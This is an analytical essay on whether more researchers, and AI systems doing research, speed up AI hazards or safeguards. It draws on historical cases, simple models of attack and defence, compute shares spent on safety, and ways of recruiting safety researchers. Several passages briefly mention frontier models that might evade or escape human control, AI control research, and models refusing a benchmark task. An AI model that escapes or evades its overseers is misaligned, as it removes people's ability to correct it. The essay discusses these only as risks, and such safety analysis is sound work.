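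Studies of how AI systems choose research ideas support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals lowest, relative to the real papers, on expected success. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

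This pattern probably favours capability. A developer can often find out within hours whether a change has made a model better at mathematics. The LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that it is much harder to quantify whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each test of a remedy could take a long time. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

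To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose AI can take over 80 percent of capability work but only 40 percent of safety work, and people must do the rest at their usual speed.

| | Share AI can take over | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| Safety | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

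The real shares are unknown, and capability and safety research both include some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard. Chen and colleagues' project was safety research, and frmsaul wants the field to build more benchmarks so that AI can do more safety research. Some capability work is hard to measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, and METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to well-specified tasks.

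AI's judgement may be improving as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult points in real research sessions. In that experiment, Claude's choice of the next step held up against the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

The two "taste" tests are also hard to compare. TasteVal scores models against experimental results, while TASTE scores them by whether they agree with people. Safety researchers disagree a lot about what is promising, so a low score on TASTE may partly reflect different opinions rather than worse judgement.

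### Where the computing power goes

Owners could try to make up for slower progress on safety by giving it most of the AI labour. They have nearly complete control over what AI systems work on, although Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. This would help a great deal with measurable safety problems, most of which nobody has yet tried to solve with thousands of agents. But in the example above, even unlimited AI labour makes safety research only 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the number of people who do the remaining 60 percent of the work would then raise that to 3.3 times. A company that wanted safety to keep pace would therefore have to move people to it as well as computing power.

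Safety appears to get a small share of the computing power that Anthropic devotes to AI research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of that computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research used about 12 percent. Non-safety work therefore got roughly 16 times as much as safety did.

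That ratio overstates the imbalance in effort. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, and Chen and colleagues' experiments needed only half an hour on one processor. The estimate is also Anthropic's own and covers only one week. Still, if the company were using its AI researchers mainly for safety, one would expect a higher figure.

Companies do not reliably keep their promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered that share.

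In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log and classify every use of their processors and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen would count any work that advances capability as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Under that rule, much research on training with human feedback would move to the capability category, and Anthropic's 6 percent might shrink. Because companies would have an incentive to mislabel projects, they would also have to describe about 30 of their non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power each used.

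## What separates the cases that favoured safeguards from those that did not

The table below compares the nine influxes. "First to deliver" is the side that first had something usable, and the next column shows how long the other side took. The Soviet biologists have two rows because their work changed so much after 1991.

| Influx | Main employers | How the newcomers divided | First to deliver | How long the other side took | Verdict |
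|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee physicists, 1933–1946 | Universities, then the British and American governments | Mostly the bomb; some also worked on safeguards | Hazard | 12 years until the IAEA opened | Hazard |
| Foreign nuclear trainees, from 1953 | Their own governments | Mostly civilian work, some weapons work | Hazard, as skills | 16 years until the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Undetermined |
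| Soviet biologists, to 1991 | The Soviet state | About evenly between weapons and medicine, by one account | Hazard | Little public benefit on record | Hazard |
| Soviet biologists, after 1991 | The same institutes, partly on Western grants | Mostly civilian projects | Hazard, as existing skills | Over two years until the first grants | Safeguards, slightly |
| American biodefence, after 2001 | Universities and federal agencies | Almost all on defence | Hazard, as wider access to germs | About 17 years for several main products | Safeguards so far |
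| University cryptographers, from 1976 | Universities | The same people designed and attacked ciphers | Safeguard | 20 years until a warning about extortion | Safeguards |
| Searchers for software flaws | Software makers, brokers, governments, criminals | Reporting, selling and attacking, in unknown shares | Varies by flaw | About 11 weeks to repair a browser flaw | Safeguards where updates are fast |
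| AI researchers, from 2012 | Companies and universities | Mostly capability | Hazard, as more capable AI | Unfinished | Hazard so far |
| AI safety trainees, from 2021 | Nonprofits and AI companies | About 8 in safety for each in capability | Too early to say | Too early to say | Undetermined |
| AI systems as researchers | AI companies | About 6 percent of research computing on safety, at one company in one week | Hazard, as more capable AI | Unfinished | Undetermined |

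The verdicts are judgements, and some could change. One serious laboratory escape could reverse the verdict on biodefence, where the hazard grew first but has done little harm so far. AI has not caused a catastrophe either, but companies have built far more capable systems without a reliable way to control them.

### Four explanations

Perhaps a field produces what its employers pay for. The Soviet biologists are the best evidence for this, since many of them made weapons for one employer and did civilian research for another. But Yugoslavia's government wanted a bomb, had hundreds of foreign-trained scientists and got almost nothing. The AI companies fit worst, because their founders wanted safety, at least in part, and became leading builders of powerful AI. Cryptography also fits poorly. Universities had no particular plan to protect the public, and Rogaway complained that cryptographers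 chose problems that interested one another, yet their work protected people.

The speed and cost of repairing a weakness are a better guide in computing. Programmers can patch most software flaws, and cryptographers can drop a broken cipher before anyone depends on it, but no similar repair can protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Biodefence fits this pattern badly. Some of its vaccines took 17 years, yet the verdict still favours safeguards, mainly because attacks have been rare.

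AI also fits this pattern poorly. Safeguards should have been favoured, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, and AI agents needed only days to reduce ten known failures in small models. But researchers could already measure those failures, and a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes releasing a model for download as irreversible.

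Slow institutions did the most damage in the nuclear and biological cases. The treaty banning biological weapons began without inspections, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001. Cryptography also depended on slow institutions. NIST took eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards, and organisations need years more to adopt them. The delay was tolerable because large quantum computers were taking even longer to arrive. A safeguard that takes 12 years however many people work on it, as in the example with 900 and 100 researchers, is a problem only if the hazard takes less time. Health physics is an exception among the nuclear safeguards because it developed alongside the bomb.

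The source of the danger best separates the cases with a clear verdict. Added talent favoured the hazard in the three cases where the field's own leaders built the dangerous technology: the atomic bomb, the Soviet biological weapons and the most capable AI systems. It favoured safeguards in cryptography, software security and biodefence, where most of the leading researchers were trying to stop threats from other people.

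There are exceptions within those fields. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks was a biodefence scientist, and the WannaCry program used an attack tool stolen from the NSA. Foreign nuclear training as a whole fits the pattern badly. The countries that supplied the training led the field, and the danger came from some of the recipients, so safeguards should have done well, but the evidence is mixed.

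Part of this success is unsurprising, because a hazard made by a field's leaders will appear at the front of the field. In state weapons programmes, the source of the danger is also hard to separate from the employer's aim, since a government that wants a weapon hires leading scientists to build it. The two can be separated in the AI companies, whose founders aimed partly at safety while the danger came from the companies' own systems. There the hazard is so far ahead of the safeguards, but this is only one case and it is still unfolding.

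### If attackers are always behind

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, suggests that danger from outsiders might be easier to manage because new technologies are usually expensive, so large organisations get them first. People who want to cause mass harm tend to form small groups, because few others want to join them. For example, only states have ever built nuclear weapons, and the atomic bomb project employed about one in 1,000 American workers at its peak.

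Clancy turns this into a simple model:

1. The number of technological capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year. If large organisations start with *A*<sub>0</sub>, after *t* years they have *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>.
2. Small groups get each capability *T* years later, so they have *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *g*)<sup>*t* − *T*</sup>.
3. A share *s* of capabilities is useful for safety and a share *o* for attack.
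4. Large organisations use the safe capabilities, and only small groups use the offensive ones.

Dividing the safe capabilities in use by the offensive ones gives

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

Faster growth therefore improves the ratio of defence to attack whenever attackers lag at all, even if science produces many more ways to attack than to defend. If it produces equal shares of each and attackers lag by ten years, the ratio is 1.22 at 2 percent annual growth and 1.48 at 4 percent.

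AI might let small groups use a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. The ratio then becomes

*s* / (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>]).

Clancy's appendix mistakenly prints 1 in place of this formula's first *x*, but his own starting equation leads to *x*. If AI supplies half of what attackers lack, the ratio at 4 percent growth falls from 1.48 to 1.19, and doubling the growth rate then improves the ratio by 9 percent instead of 21 percent. If AI supplies everything they lack, the growth rate has no effect on the ratio.

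Two further changes to the assumptions do more damage to the result:

| Safe capabilities for each offensive one, with *s* = *o* | 2% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lag by 10 years | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| AI supplies half of what attackers lack | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Attackers' lag falls from 10 to 5 years when growth doubles | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Leaders create the hazard and safeguards lag by 10 years | 0.82 | 0.68 |

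Clancy assumes the lag is fixed, but faster progress may shorten it. Small groups often have to wait until a technology becomes cheap, and research helps lower the price. Pilz and colleagues note that training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the lag halves whenever growth doubles, faster growth doesn't put attackers any further behind.

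Pilz and colleagues also partly support Clancy's view. The progress that lets small developers train models as good as older ones also lets the largest developers train better ones, so the largest can stay ahead and use their lead to build defences. They warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where defence could be much harder than attack even with a better model.

The result fails when leaders create the hazard, because then the hazard has no lag. The ratio is *s*/*o*, however fast science grows. If the safeguards need another *D* years, the ratio becomes (*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)<sup>−*D*</sup>, so faster growth makes matters worse, as in the last row of the table. The atomic bomb, one of Clancy's examples of what only a large organisation could do, was itself a hazard of this kind.

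Clancy left the dangers of advanced AI out of his report partly because companies outside academic science drive progress in AI. His argument is least reassuring about the largest AI developers, whose models Pilz and colleagues expect to be the first to show dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control.

Cryptography and biodefence fit Clancy's assumptions better. Aum Shinrikyo had money and some trained scientists, and still failed to spread anthrax. But a better ratio of defences to offensive capabilities does not necessarily reduce the absolute danger. After 20 years of growth at 4 percent, attackers who lag ten years behind would have about a fifth more offensive capabilities than at 2 percent. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, having more defences against the others would not help much.

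Clancy's larger calculations are also less encouraging than this formula. He considers a programme that brings dangerous biotechnology forward by one year but also makes science better at reducing the danger. To avoid raising the overall extinction risk, the programme would have to cut the annual risk by about 2 percent, but Clancy estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by only 0.26 percent.

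He is more hopeful that science will eventually end the dangerous period. Experts' forecasts in a tournament implied that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 percent of humanity would rise to about 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13 percent by 2100. If faster science brings forward both the rise and the fall, people spend less time at risk. Research funding can arrive quickly after a scare, as it did in 2001, but the vaccines took much longer.

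### What happens when both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not need attackers to be behind. In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
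|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacking and defending sides both grow, the attacker benefits until each side has found half the flaws. After that, the defender benefits because few flaws are left.

The balance shifts this way only if fully protecting a weak point stops attacks there and the defender can eventually protect every weak point. The attacker must also be able to find gaps at lower levels of effort, and the overall outcome must depend on what happens at the individual weak points.

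Missile defence probably fails the requirement that the defender can protect everything. If each interceptor stops its target nine times out of ten, an average of one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and ten get through when there are 100 on each side. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would hit one another. The problem is worse with nuclear weapons, since a single missile can destroy a city.

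Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later work. Complete protection against pathogens also looks difficult, because a vaccine usually covers one disease and an attacker can choose another. It is even less clear what finding every weak point would mean for an AI system that can keep learning and acting in new situations.

Ozment and Schechter found a decline in old flaws in OpenBSD, which supports the model's later stage. Firefox has since provided a much faster test. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release, and that an early version of Claude Mythos led to 271 fixes two releases later. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the flaws "finite" in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* and says that defenders can "finally find them all".

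They may be right in the long run. But within a few months a stronger AI model found more than ten times as many flaws, so the first search was far from complete, and nobody knows how many the second one missed. Programmers also keep adding flaws, which the theoretical model doesn't account for.

More seriously, in the model, a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Mythos to search important software for flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had repaired 75 of them, or about 14 percent. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

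If both sides find 90 flaws out of 100 but the defender repairs only 14 percent of its finds, the attacker has about 79 usable flaws, instead of the 9 it would have if the defender repaired them all. The 14 percent figure is early, from when many of the reports were still within the usual 90 days for repair, and Anthropic thought it had probably failed to count some patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was something "fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding details.

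Repairs went faster when companies worked on their own code. Anthropic's business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In an earlier post, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) expected the technology to favour defenders if they could write patches and get them to users quickly.

AI may also help defenders by making both sides' searches for flaws more alike. If their tools tend to find the same flaws, the attacker will find fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe made this point in 2019, well before AI companies' models began finding the same mistakes independently. This overlap helps only if the defender repairs the flaws before the attacker uses them.

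### When publishing helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have gotten a piece of knowledge without its publication and whether they could use it. For defenders, they ask how many people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to spread. Publication matters most to attackers who have enough skill to use a result but not enough to discover it themselves, a middle range they call the "Goldilocks zone".

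Two cases from cryptography support this approach. Researchers could safely publish their attack on SIKE because the algorithm was still a candidate for standardisation, but the attack on MD5 exposed systems that already used it.

The case for openness is much weaker in nuclear research. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The Paris group's results in 1939 helped governments see that a bomb might be possible but gave people no protection from one. The influenza papers are harder to judge. Recognising a dangerous strain could help health officials, but only if they have a vaccine or some other way to respond.

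AI can widen the middle range by letting less skilled attackers use published results, as Epoch's test with Firefox fixes showed. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication usually helped defenders in software, among other fields, but their approach now suggests more caution about publishing fixes before users can install them.

In 2020, some researchers were already more doubtful about publishing AI research than about publishing software flaws. They worried that AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to repair than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. A company can introduce extra checks, but people will still tend to trust voices they recognise. Automatic detection may not help much either, because it could require someone to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

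Shevlane and Dafoe's argument mostly concerns deliberate misuse, but in an appendix they extend it to accidents, where the fault lies in the technology itself and researchers may be able to fix it before they publish. Sharing a way to prevent AI from escaping human control could do a lot of good, since every developer might use it. But training on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it made AI much easier to sell.

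An influx of talent spreads knowledge through people as well as papers. Stricter publication rules would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union, or former American intelligence staff from joining Project Raven.

### Putting protective technology first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but might change the order in which technologies arrive. This idea became known as differential technology development. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop it under a new name and compare it with promoting low-emission energy to limit climate change. They suggest advancing three kinds of technology:

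- defensive technology, such as a vaccine against a possible weapon;
- safety technology, such as an electronic lock on a nuclear bomb;
- substitutes, such as a cipher that can replace one a quantum computer could break.

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival, and Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible. Post-quantum cryptography is the clearest success among the nine cases. Researchers knew which methods a quantum computer would threaten, universities and companies were willing to work on replacements, and the first standards were ready before anyone had a machine that could break the old methods. The smallpox vaccine licensed in 2019 is another example, although its largest use so far has been against mpox.

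Delaying the hazard has been harder. Szilard's 1939 secrecy campaign failed. Censorship worked from 1940, but it also helped alert the Soviet Union to the American programme.

The order of development still matters under Clancy's model, because faster science automatically helps defenders only if attackers lag behind. Changing that order matters most when they don't.

Critics also question whether anyone can label a technology protective in advance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that the effect depends mostly on politics and on how rivals respond. Missile defences, for example, can be destabilising because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where it considers some protective work very promising if carefully planned. Even in biology, though,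 rivals may see defence as a threat, as Soviet officials did with American biodefence.

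## Ways of recruiting AI safety researchers

An organisation that wants more people working on AI safeguards can train newcomers, persuade capability researchers to switch, or hire senior researchers who can supervise others. It can also place people in governments and independent testing groups, or hire the managers, policy staff and organisers that researchers depend on. Most of these choices also affect the field's hazards.

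| Strategy | Safeguard side | Hazard side |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Gains most of the graduates, after a delay | Gains the graduates who take capability jobs |
| Converting capability researchers | Gains experienced people | Loses them until employers find replacements |
| Recruiting senior people as mentors | Can take on more juniors | Loses someone only if the recruit worked on capability |
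| Placing people in governments and independent evaluators | Gains outside checks on companies | Gains little, apart from tests that developers can use |
| Hiring generalists, policy staff and managers | Gets more from its existing researchers | Gains little, unless the employer builds AI |

### Moving people compared with adding them

In the worked example at the start, 900 people were advancing a hazard due in year 10, and 100 were building a safeguard due two years later. If 50 of the 900 switch sides, the hazard arrives in year 10.6 and the safeguard in year 8, which gives the safeguard a lead of 2.6 years. Adding 100 newcomers, split evenly between the two sides, also moved the safeguard to year 8, but it brought the hazard forward to year 9.5, so the lead was only 1.5 years.

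An even split is a pessimistic assumption, since MATS reports that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. The next table includes a case where 50 newcomers split in that ratio. It shows how many years before the hazard the safeguard arrives, with negative numbers where it arrives after.

| | Output grows with head count | Output grows with its square root | Safeguard needs 12 years regardless |
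|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 100 newcomers, split evenly | 1.5 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| 50 newcomers, split 8 to 1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| 50 converts, nobody replaces them | 2.6 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| 50 converts, employers replace them all | 2.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 |

Conversion gives the best result per person in every column, even if employers replace everyone who leaves, because the safeguard side is so much smaller than the hazard side. Replacement matters most when the safeguard takes a fixed time, because conversion can then help only by slowing the hazard, and full replacement cancels that benefit.

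Real employers probably fall between these extremes. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is a bottleneck for these companies. The person who gets an offer is also likely to be better at the job than the next applicant. If so, a company that loses a good researcher is worse off even if it fills the post. But the companies can pay more to attract a replacement, and a capability researcher who leaves one company may join another.

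People who leave AI companies don't necessarily take up safety work. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left the company by February 2026. That same month, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a public warning and planned to write poetry in Britain. His departure took an experienced person away from work on safeguards.

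Persuasion is the main difficulty. Machine learning employs hundreds of thousands of people, counting engineers, and the safety field doesn't have the time to talk to each of them. A campaign could focus on those who do most to advance general capability, perhaps fewer than a thousand people. But they are among the best paid, and a safety nonprofit has to ask AI researchers to take a pay cut, whereas Western grants reached Soviet weapons scientists after their salaries had collapsed. Some prominent AI researchers have also spent many hours on the arguments about catastrophic risk without changing their minds. A clumsy campaign could harden their views, or convince a reckless listener that powerful AI is worth racing for.

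A cheaper approach is to help capability researchers who already have doubts about their work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* begins by asking readers whether they work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon, and offers career advice. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many capability researchers have moved into safety research because of such advice.

### How much recruiters can influence careers

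There is better evidence that programmes influence newcomers. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60 percent of respondents named something the organisation had funded among their main influences, without a list to choose from. Conferences run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, came up in 12 percent of answers, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in 11 percent.

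Apart from the survey's sampling bias, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cautions that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Since then, many more people have learned about AI risk from the news or from using AI, so any one programme may now be less decisive.

Bergal also asked nine people how they had entered the field. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A student group, a careers call and a year of internships helped change his mind, and he now does safety research at Google DeepMind. He resembles the most favourable kind of newcomer, since his alternative was a job outside AI and he ended up working on safeguards. But Bergal chose people whose work she admired, so she would not have included a student who joined the same kind of group and then went to build larger models.

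### The shortage of supervisors

Training more newcomers helps only if organisations can employ them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. They therefore wanted recruits who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

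Suppose a group has ten senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and 60 suitable juniors want to join. The group can take 40. Another junior applicant wouldn't change that, but another senior researcher would let five more people start work, the new supervisor and four juniors. Some managers already have far more than four people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI might be responsible for 10 to 20 people, and that one in Anthropic's alignment group had 18.

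Senior recruits are harder to find, and MATS has long wanted more of them. In 2023 about 10 percent of its participants were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS doubted that the AI safety community was reaching such people well. By January 2026 the median fellow was 27, and MATS was considering a residency of one or two years for senior researchers. Established academics may be the most promising group, because they can bring students with them and don't have to leave a capability team.

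Employers also asked for better ways to choose among juniors. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. They also wanted mentors to write standardised assessments, since academics praise nearly everyone in ordinary references.

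The interviews give a plausible picture of what employers need, but they don't measure it. MATS chose the organisations and spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. It also has an interest in the finding that employers need well-trained recruits with references from known mentors, because it supplies such recruits.

### Generalists, managers and policy staff

In 2026 several people who run training programmes argued that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. By generalists they meant people who can manage projects, run organisations, recruit staff and bring others together. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, that programmes would train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 others. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of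 applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people responded when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

The shortage partly depends on what employers count as qualified. They often want someone who is committed to reducing AI risk and already knows the field, which rules out most experienced managers. An accountant or lawyer may need neither, so employers could ease part of the shortage by dropping these requirements for such roles. The requirements are easier to justify for managers who choose researchers or projects, because those who cannot tell useful safety work from ordinary product work may fund the wrong work.

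MATS's interviews only partly support the argument. Employers wanted more people who could manage research and explain it to others, but technical groups still mainly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. The two findings are compatible if many researchers appear qualified but few meet the employers' standards.

The argument for recruiting generalists is that a few of them can help many other people enter the field. BlueDot Impact has seven staff, and its courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those people only 10 percent more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. That is about 14 per current staff member.

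The 10 percent is an assumption, and the same multiplication applies to harm. If the courses led 1 percent of the other 6,000 people into capability work they would not otherwise have done, that would add 60 capability researchers, or 0.6 for each added safety researcher to offset. A good organiser therefore increases a programme's harms as well as its benefits, which makes it more important that the programme has the right aims.

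Bergal goes further. She thinks many of the people now joining groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting or helping to lead organisations that bring others into the field. She helps fund such work, so she sees its successes directly. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many could. A weak founder could use up money and mentors' time that a good research team needed.

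MATS's interviewees said many technically strong candidates for policy work did not understand how government works, including which agencies exist and what powers they have. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so they recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Unlike programming skills, knowledge of government is of little use for building a larger model, but it could help a company lobby against regulation.

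### Filtering for motive

MATS has used low pay and difficult application questions to deter people who only want a way into the AI industry, though in 2023 its pay was still higher than comparable academic salaries. It also required knowledge equivalent to an introductory AI safety course and advertised mainly through safety groups, specialist job boards and word of mouth.

Low pay over a few months is a weak test of whether applicants care about safety when a well-paid job may follow. Suppose someone gives up $20,000 by choosing a safety fellowship over an industry internship. If the fellowship leads to a company job at $350,000 a year instead of a nonprofit job at $150,000, the higher salary makes up the loss in about five weeks. An ambitious applicant with no interest in safety could reasonably make that choice. Low pay over a whole career would be a much stronger test, but it would also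 drive away people who care about safety and have children or debts.

Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, had wanted to work on AI safety for years but worried about money and a stable career. He says personal grants removed those worries. A reader of Bergal's essay proposed a kind of insurance for people who leave good jobs to build up the field. If their project failed and they couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. They would still take an initial pay cut, but with much less risk.

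Required study teaches applicants something even if their motives are mixed, and it may make them think about whether they want to build more capable AI at all. But anyone can learn the expected answers, and the requirement excludes good researchers who have not yet encountered the subject. The requirement also seems to have loosened. By 2026 Kidd still recommended an introductory course, but said that selection put little weight on broad knowledge because many mentors did not ask for it. Evidence of completed research, which AI companies also look for, counted for more.

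Screening recruits does little about what happens after they are hired. Frontier companies offer safety researchers higher pay, access to unreleased models, more computing power and talented colleagues. Shares that vest over several years give them a reason to stay. Bilal Chughtai, who collected the arguments before joining a frontier company's safety team, warns in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* that people tend to drift towards the views of those around them. They may come to worry less about AI because their colleagues have good arguments, or just because their colleagues aren't worried.

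80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who still owns shares in an AI company. It is therefore probably easier to move from an evaluator to a company than the other way around, though company experience would make many evaluation staff better at their work. Funders could help by paying people enough that they can afford to sell their shares and change jobs.

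### Whether to send recruits to frontier companies

Habryka's test is whether a programme sends people to jobs with incentives to favour stronger AI or to jobs where they help others understand it. He also counted the pursuit of personal power as a bad incentive, and said the test was a short guide to a more complicated judgement. MATS gets a mixed result because its alumni go to both frontier companies and independent evaluators. Government jobs don't automatically pass, since an official whose ministry wants to beat a foreign rival may also have reasons to favour stronger AI.

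One argument for recruiting safety researchers into AI companies is that they are most needed where the dangerous systems are. Chughtai points out that an outside researcher must hope that someone at the company reads a paper, believes it and changes the product. An employee has a manager whose job includes arguing for that change. If powerful AI arrives soon, companies may not adopt outside ideas in time.

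*Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects this reasoning for much the same reasons as Ellen. The essay adds that companies select against research that doesn't serve their main goal, and that developers can use even tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving a product. The last point also applies to independent evaluators if they publish their tests.

Much of this dispute is about how much difference one additional recruit makes. Chughtai reports that many more people want to join frontier safety teams than the companies can hire. A training programme that adds one more strong applicant may therefore improve a team only slightly, while an evaluation organisation with few good applicants could gain a researcher it would otherwise lack. The next graduate could thus be more useful elsewhere, even if the companies' safety teams are the most important in the world.

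New research directions have often come from outside AI companies. Chughtai gives the example of AI control, which Redwood Research developed before companies took it up. Outsiders can also contradict a company in public, but METR's study of Anthropic showed that an evaluator depends on the company's cooperation. A sensible programme would probably send some people to the companies, but fewer than would go there if people chose jobs by pay.

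*Don't just aim for frontier labs* proposes placing safety staff in banks, hospitals and other organisations that use AI. Since 2011 American regulators have expected banks to check the financial models they use, even when someone else built them. People in these jobs add almost nothing to frontier capability and can catch failures that appear only when a system has access to real records or money. They would have much less influence over a model that escaped its developer's control, so these jobs better suit people who worry more about everyday failures than about catastrophe.

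### If AI overtakes the recruits

A reader of Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start studying or working on AI safety over the following year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability, and so would already put less effort into reaching beginners. On this view, how quickly a recruit becomes useful matters a great deal. If AI overtakes ordinary researchers in two years, a student who needs three years of training contributes no research, a fellow who needs one year contributes for one year, and an experienced researcher who switches to safety and needs three months contributes for 21 months.

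Bergal replied that the delay is often under a year, even for some university students, though she thought the objection was partly right about work with school pupils. MATS's interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. Both points favour recruiting converts and senior people over beginners. But researchers learn the judgement needed to supervise AI partly by doing junior work, so a field that stopped training beginners would run short of supervisors if AI progressed more slowly than expected.

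The objection that AI could replace new recruits is weaker for policy and communication, where people often want to deal with a person they trust. In research, AI has so far improved fastest on tasks with a clear score, and it was barely better than chance at picking promising safety projects. A beginner who learns to run standard experiments on a small model is therefore more likely to be replaced than one who learns to decide which experiments are worth running.
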